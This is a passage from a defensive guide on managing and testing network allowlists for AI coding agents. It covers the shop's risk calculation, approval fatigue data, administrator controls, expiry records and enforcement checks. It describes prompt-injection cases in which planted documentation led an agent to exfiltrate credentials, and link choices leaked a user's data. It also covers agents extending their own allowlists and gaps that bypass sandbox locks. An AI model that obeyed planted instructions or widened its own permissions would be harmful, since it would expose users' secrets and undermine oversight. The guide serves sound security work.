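The requested site is also a source of text that the agent will read, and that text may contain malicious instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that site owners, contributors and attackers can all place instructions in web pages. Documentation is a plausible place for them. Willison described a case in November 2025 in which PromptArmor hid instructions in a page presented as an integration guide for an Oracle product. Antigravity, Google's coding tool, read the page, collected code and cloud credentials, and sent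 them to webhook.site, a service that records incoming requests for its users. Antigravity allowed that domain by default, so the page's author could receive the data without controlling a listed host.

The documentation site is also a weak sink. It has no uploads or accounts, and the only form the team finds is a feedback box under each page. But the delivery company can see which pages a visitor opens. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul used page visits alone to get a user's name, home city and employer out of Claude. Claude followed a series of links on a site that Paul controlled, and the choice of links spelled out the information. Anthropic has since stopped Claude's fetching tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

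Under the fixed rule, the team would have to refuse the site because an outsider can read its logs. It considers an exception because the delivery company is a contractor that already receives customers' addresses, and because page visits could carry the shop's code only very slowly. For this request, the formula needs a small change. A sink mainly increases the chance of a route, but a source also increases the number of planted instructions the agent follows. The team therefore calculates the total expected loss before and after the addition:

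- **Before:** 1 followed injection × 0.03 chance of a route × $200,000 = $6,000 a year
- **After:** 1.05 followed injections × 0.04 chance of a route × $200,000 = $8,400 a year

The site adds $2,400 a year, or about $280 over six weeks. It would save 20 minutes in each of 30 runs, which is worth $900.

The team approves the exact host name for six weeks. The proxy lets the agent read only the API pages and their examples, and it blocks the feedback box and any URL with a query string. The company's user forum stays blocked because it has a different host name. The team records the exception and its main danger, which is that the delivery company, or someone who broke into its site, could slowly learn small pieces of private data.

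The answer would be less clear if the list still contained a public code host. With a 0.6 chance that a route out already existed, the same site would add about $930 over the six weeks, roughly as much as it saves. An instruction planted in the documentation could then make the agent send the shop's code out through the code host, without using the delivery company's site.

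## Who may extend the list, and how entries are removed

The shop's reviews protect it only if every new entry is reviewed. In many products, a developer can also add a domain by answering a prompt or editing a settings file, and the entry can stay on the list for years after the task is finished. The length of a list therefore depends on who may add entries and whether anyone removes old ones.

### Approval at the moment of a block

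A prompt lets the developer, who knows the task, decide whether to allow a domain. They can see which command failed and often know whether the project needs the download. An administrator would have to ask the developer, who might then wait a day for a decision.

An approval can last longer than the developer needs it to. In Claude Code, a developer with only a single download in mind can approve a host permanently. NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, wants a new approval each time and considers one approval for many runs ("Allow-once / run-many") inadequate.

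*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study that interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, gives this view some support. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running, all of which can change before the same host comes up again. The paper advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

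Fatigue is also the main objection to asking every time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that users can escape it by turning off all prompts, but that this is unsafe in most situations. It describes a sandbox as a safe but "high-maintenance" alternative, because somebody has to configure each new capability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds a similar trade-off across products: "always allow" reduces fatigue but silently widens what the agent may do, while a sandbox keeps the limits fixed only if it is configured correctly.

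The two sides disagree less than they seem to. NVIDIA also warns that approving becomes a habit, and recommends tight allowlists for routine traffic so that prompts remain an infrequent fallback. Approving each request is manageable twice a week, but not at every package download.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement when its own staff use Codex. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks some, such as pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Users can approve an action once or for the session, so an approval doesn't have to become a permanent entry. OpenAI has also turned on an automatic reviewer that can approve low-risk requests in place of a person.

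### How often people say yes

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. It didn't explain how it calculated either figure. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those too, so the 97% figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence, because paid testers refused only 13.6% of them.

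Anthropic also found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node.js program, which is practically the same as allowing any command. Nobody has published comparable figures for domains, but if users treat domain prompts the same way, their lists will grow quickly.

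Smaller studies found similar habits. Of the 16 AI agent users screened in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts and three read the prompts carefully. Participants were recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In the same study, participants chose a limited permission 3.5 times as often when they used Conleash, a tool that offers narrower permissions at the prompt. Apparently, some people who click "Always Allow" would accept a narrower permission if it were as easy to choose.

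*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command (some reports involved both). A domain prompt has the second problem too, because it can show the host's name, but the user may have no way to tell what the command will send there.

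An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests the opposite. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and the third first wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

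People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than people who approved each action, about 11 instead of 18, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

A session of 18 prompts is short, so the result doesn't contradict the decline Anthropic saw after 50. It does suggest that letting users write their own rules in advance won't keep a list short. Most users postpone the decision, so someone else has to be willing to write the "never" rules.

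### Lists that an administrator controls

According to Anthropic, administrators can use Claude Code's allowManagedDomainsOnly setting to limit the sandbox to domains in the organisation's managed settings. The sandbox then blocks all other domains without asking the user. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *GitHub Puts Guardrails on Copilot's Sandbox Inside JetBrains IDEs* that administrators can now also set and enforce GitHub Copilot's file and network limits centrally in those code editors.

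GitLab offers two modes. An instance administrator, or the owner of a top-level group on GitLab.com, sets a baseline and decides whether projects may extend it. Each project can then put its own settings in a file called agent-config.yml:

| Setting in the project's file | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed domains | Added to the administrator's list | Ignored |
| Denied domains | Added to the administrator's list | Added to the administrator's list |
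| GitLab's recommended domains | The project's choice overrides the administrator's | The project can only turn them off |
| Access to all Unix sockets (local connections to other programs) | The project's choice overrides the administrator's | The project can only turn it off |

Flexible mode is generous. With one line, a project can turn on all 171 recommended domains, even if the administrator had left them off.

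Claude Science, Anthropic's application for research work, supports both approaches. By default, members manage the list on their own computers. An organisation can take over the list, and according to Anthropic, the application then stops using any domains that members had added. In both cases, a built-in blocklist covers common places to send stolen data, such as anonymous upload sites, paste services and chat addresses that accept posts without an account. Neither members nor administrators can remove entries from it. More products should include a fixed blocklist like this, because few analyses need an anonymous paste site and users don't have to decide whether to allow one.

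Central control makes teams wait, and it also increases exposure when many teams share one list. An administrator who serves forty teams with one list has to include every domain that any of them needs, so each team's agents can also reach domains that only other teams need. GitLab accepts up to 500 allowed domains in such a list. A short baseline for everybody, plus a reviewed list for each project, exposes less than one long list that only an administrator can edit.

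The locks also have gaps. In Claude Code, no managed setting stops developers from adding to excludedCommands, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. In GitLab, a project can choose its own container image, and if the image lacks the sandbox software, neither mode's rules apply. Even if an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory, GitLab only checks for a command with the right name, and the project controls which program that command runs. GitLab therefore suggests adding a firewall that the project cannot change, on the machine that runs the job.

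### Three reasonable files, one unreviewed list

Claude Code reads settings from several places. For settings that hold a single value, such as whether the sandbox is on, the organisation's choice wins. For lists, it combines the entries from every file. Suppose the online shop uses it without the managed-only setting:

| Settings file | Domain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings, from the company | packages.shop.example | The internal package mirror, from which outsiders can't collect data |
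| Project settings, shared with the code | docs.delivery.example | The delivery company's documentation, approved for six weeks |
| User settings, on one developer's laptop | github.com | An open-source hobby project with no secrets |

Each author had a good reason, but when this developer opens the shop's code, the sandbox allows all three domains. The team approved the documentation site assuming that the list contained no public code host, but the list on this laptop contains one.

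To see every domain on an agent's allowlist, a reviewer has to check the combined settings on the machine where the agent runs, which Claude Code displays in the Config tab of its sandbox panel. The project's file may not include every entry, and a colleague's laptop may have different ones.

Combining deny lists is much safer, because each added line can only remove access. The company could deny github.com in its managed settings, which would override the developer's entry. It could also turn on the managed-only setting, but would then have to add the documentation site to the managed list itself.

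### Keeping the agent away from its own list

If an agent can edit its allowlist, the list no longer limits it. Even without an attacker, an agent might add a host because a download failed and editing the settings file was the obvious fix.

Claude Code's sandbox refuses to let commands write to its settings files, wherever they are. The built-in editing tools don't run inside the sandbox, so their permission rules have to protect the same files. NVIDIA goes further and says that the agent program shouldn't even be able to ask the user to approve a change to these files, and that a person should have to edit them directly. Otherwise, a planted instruction could change the settings if the user carelessly approved the request.

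In GitLab, the project's allowlist is a file in the repository where the agent works. GitLab reads the file only from the default branch, so an agent's change on another branch has no effect until someone merges it. The protection therefore depends on who can merge, and an agent with a token that permits merging could still extend its own list.

Human reviewers can also come to approve merges out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code or better judgement could explain some of this, but a reviewer who has approved the last twenty changes could easily miss a new domain in a long one.

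The Japanese edition of GitLab's guide recommends a rule requiring a security reviewer's approval for any change to the file that lists the allowed domains. Besides the domains, the file can contain a setup script, which runs before the sandbox starts and can read every token in the environment, including the access token of the user who started the job, so anyone who can change the file can affect what runs with other people's credentials.

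### What happened to firewall rules

Companies have kept lists of permitted connections in their firewalls for decades. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, Wool (2009) examined 84 rule sets that organisations used between 2003 and 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco firewalls. He looked for 36 kinds of error, all violations of common security guidelines, and counted each kind at most once per firewall.

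To compare firewalls, Wool defined a measure of complexity. For the Check Point products, it is

complexity = (rules × interfaces) + objects

where an interface is a connection to one network and an object is a named machine or group of machines. A firewall with the median number of each (79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects) would score 79 × 4 + 572 = 888. For the Cisco products, he counted the lines in the configuration file and subtracted 50 for standard text.

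More complex rule sets had more errors, for both makers. A 2004 study of 37 Check Point rule sets had found the same, and Wool concluded that "small is (still) beautiful". The errors were often basic. In 42% of the firewalls, outsiders could reach Microsoft services through which internet worms spread. More than 80% let over 256 machines send email directly to the internet, which, like an overlong allowlist, permits too much outgoing traffic. Rule sets on newer versions of the firewall software didn't have significantly fewer errors, apparently because the mistakes were in rules people had written.

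The sample probably overstates how bad firewalls were, since it came from organisations that had bought software to audit their rules, some because they could no longer manage them. Part of the correlation is also almost automatic, since 600 rules leave more room for mistakes than 20, even if people write each rule equally well. Whatever the cause, someone who maintains a list still has more mistakes to find as it grows.

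An agent's domain list is simpler than a firewall's rules and probably has fewer errors per line. Path rules, deny rules, wildcards and several merged files add back some of the complexity. Wool's results are a good reason to keep a list short enough for one person to read and explain, though they don't give a maximum length.

### An owner, a reason and an end date

Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes control SC-7, which covers the boundaries of computer systems. One enhancement to SC-7 is to deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception, as an allowlist does.

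Another enhancement of SC-7 requires an organisation to document the need for each exception and how long that need will last, review the exceptions regularly, and remove those no longer needed. NIST wrote it for connections to outside telecommunications services, but it suits agents well. An allowlist that only grows does not meet this requirement, even if it follows the first enhancement.

Claude Code and GitLab store allowed domains as plain lists of names, so the operator has to keep the rest of the record elsewhere. For the delivery company's documentation, it might look like this:

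```yaml
- host: docs.delivery.example
  owner: checkout team
  reason: API reference for the delivery integration
  sandbox_holds: private shop code, test database key
  approved: 2026-10-05
  ends: 2026-11-16
  domain_registered: 2014-03-02
```

The owner is a team because individual developers change jobs. The line about the sandbox matters if someone later adds a secret, because whoever approved the entry assumed there was only a test key. A short script can build the product's list from these records and leave out any entry whose end date has passed. Entries then expire unless somebody renews them, which is much more reliable than counting on somebody to delete them.

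End dates can also cause problems, because a build may suddenly fail when an entry expires. Warning the owner a week earlier prevents most of these failures. If a team renews the same entry three times, it probably has a lasting need for the host, and the entry should get a longer term or, better, be replaced with a mirror.

### Removing entries

Existing lists rarely have such records, so the proxy's logs are the best place to start. OpenAI exports a log of each connection that Codex's proxy allows or denies, and uses these logs to see how often the sandbox blocks or prompts and where its settings need adjusting. An operator can use the same kind of log to find entries that no request has matched in 90 days.

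An unused entry is usually safe to delete, though an entry that looks unused may be needed by a job that runs only once a quarter. If the proxy has an audit mode, as the one Zarov and colleagues built does, the operator can test the shorter list there first. The removed hosts stay reachable during the test, so the test needs an end date.

Operators can also use logs to narrow wildcards. If *.example.com has matched only two host names in three months, the operator can replace it with those two. The owner should confirm the reason for frequently used entries too, since agents sometimes request things the task doesn't need.

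Deleting a domain from the allowlist doesn't always block the host, because another settings file may contain the same domain. When a company sets up a package mirror in Claude Science, the application removes the public hosts that the mirror replaces, but a member can add one back and reach it unless the organisation manages the list. In other products, a deny rule can make a removal permanent if deny rules override allow rules. The operator should also revoke any token that the agent used only for the removed host.

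The remaining entries need occasional ownership checks, because a domain can expire and pass to a stranger, as happened with the domain Salesforce trusted. Public registration records often hide the owner's name, but they normally show when the current registration began. If that date is later than the date recorded with the entry, someone has re-registered the domain, and the operator should remove the entry until it is clear who did.

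### Testing that the list is in force

An allowlist has no effect if the sandbox isn't running. GitLab's December 2026 guide says its sandbox needs three things: an image that includes the sandbox software, a session that runs on one of GitLab's job runners, and permission to create the isolated environment. If any of them is missing, "a flow can run fine and still be unprotected," and by default the only sign is a warning in the job's log.

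People seldom read the log of a job that succeeded. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such a job fail instead, and Claude Code has a similar one called `failIfUnavailable`. Anyone who relies on a domain list should turn these settings on.

A mistake in the policy file can have the same effect. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, by Convective, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, notes that GitHub released a checker for Copilot's managed settings in September 2026. GitHub did so because badly formed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A checker finds errors in the file, but the operator still needs to run a test from inside the sandbox.

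GitLab's guide suggests a job that prints its own evidence. For a routine check, two requests are enough, one to a listed host and one to an unlisted host that would answer if nothing blocked it:

| Listed host | Unlisted host | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Refused | The list is in force |
| Answers | Answers | The sandbox is off, or it ignores the policy |
| Fails | Fails | The network is down, or the test program ignores the proxy |
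| Fails | Answers | The sandbox is using the wrong list, or the listed host is down |

An automated job can check that its sandbox is working by trying to reach an unlisted host, which should fail. A successful build is not enough evidence, because the listed hosts would respond even without a sandbox. The test takes a few seconds, so it can run at the start of every job and stop the job if the unlisted host responds. It can also try to write to the sandbox's own settings file, which should fail too.
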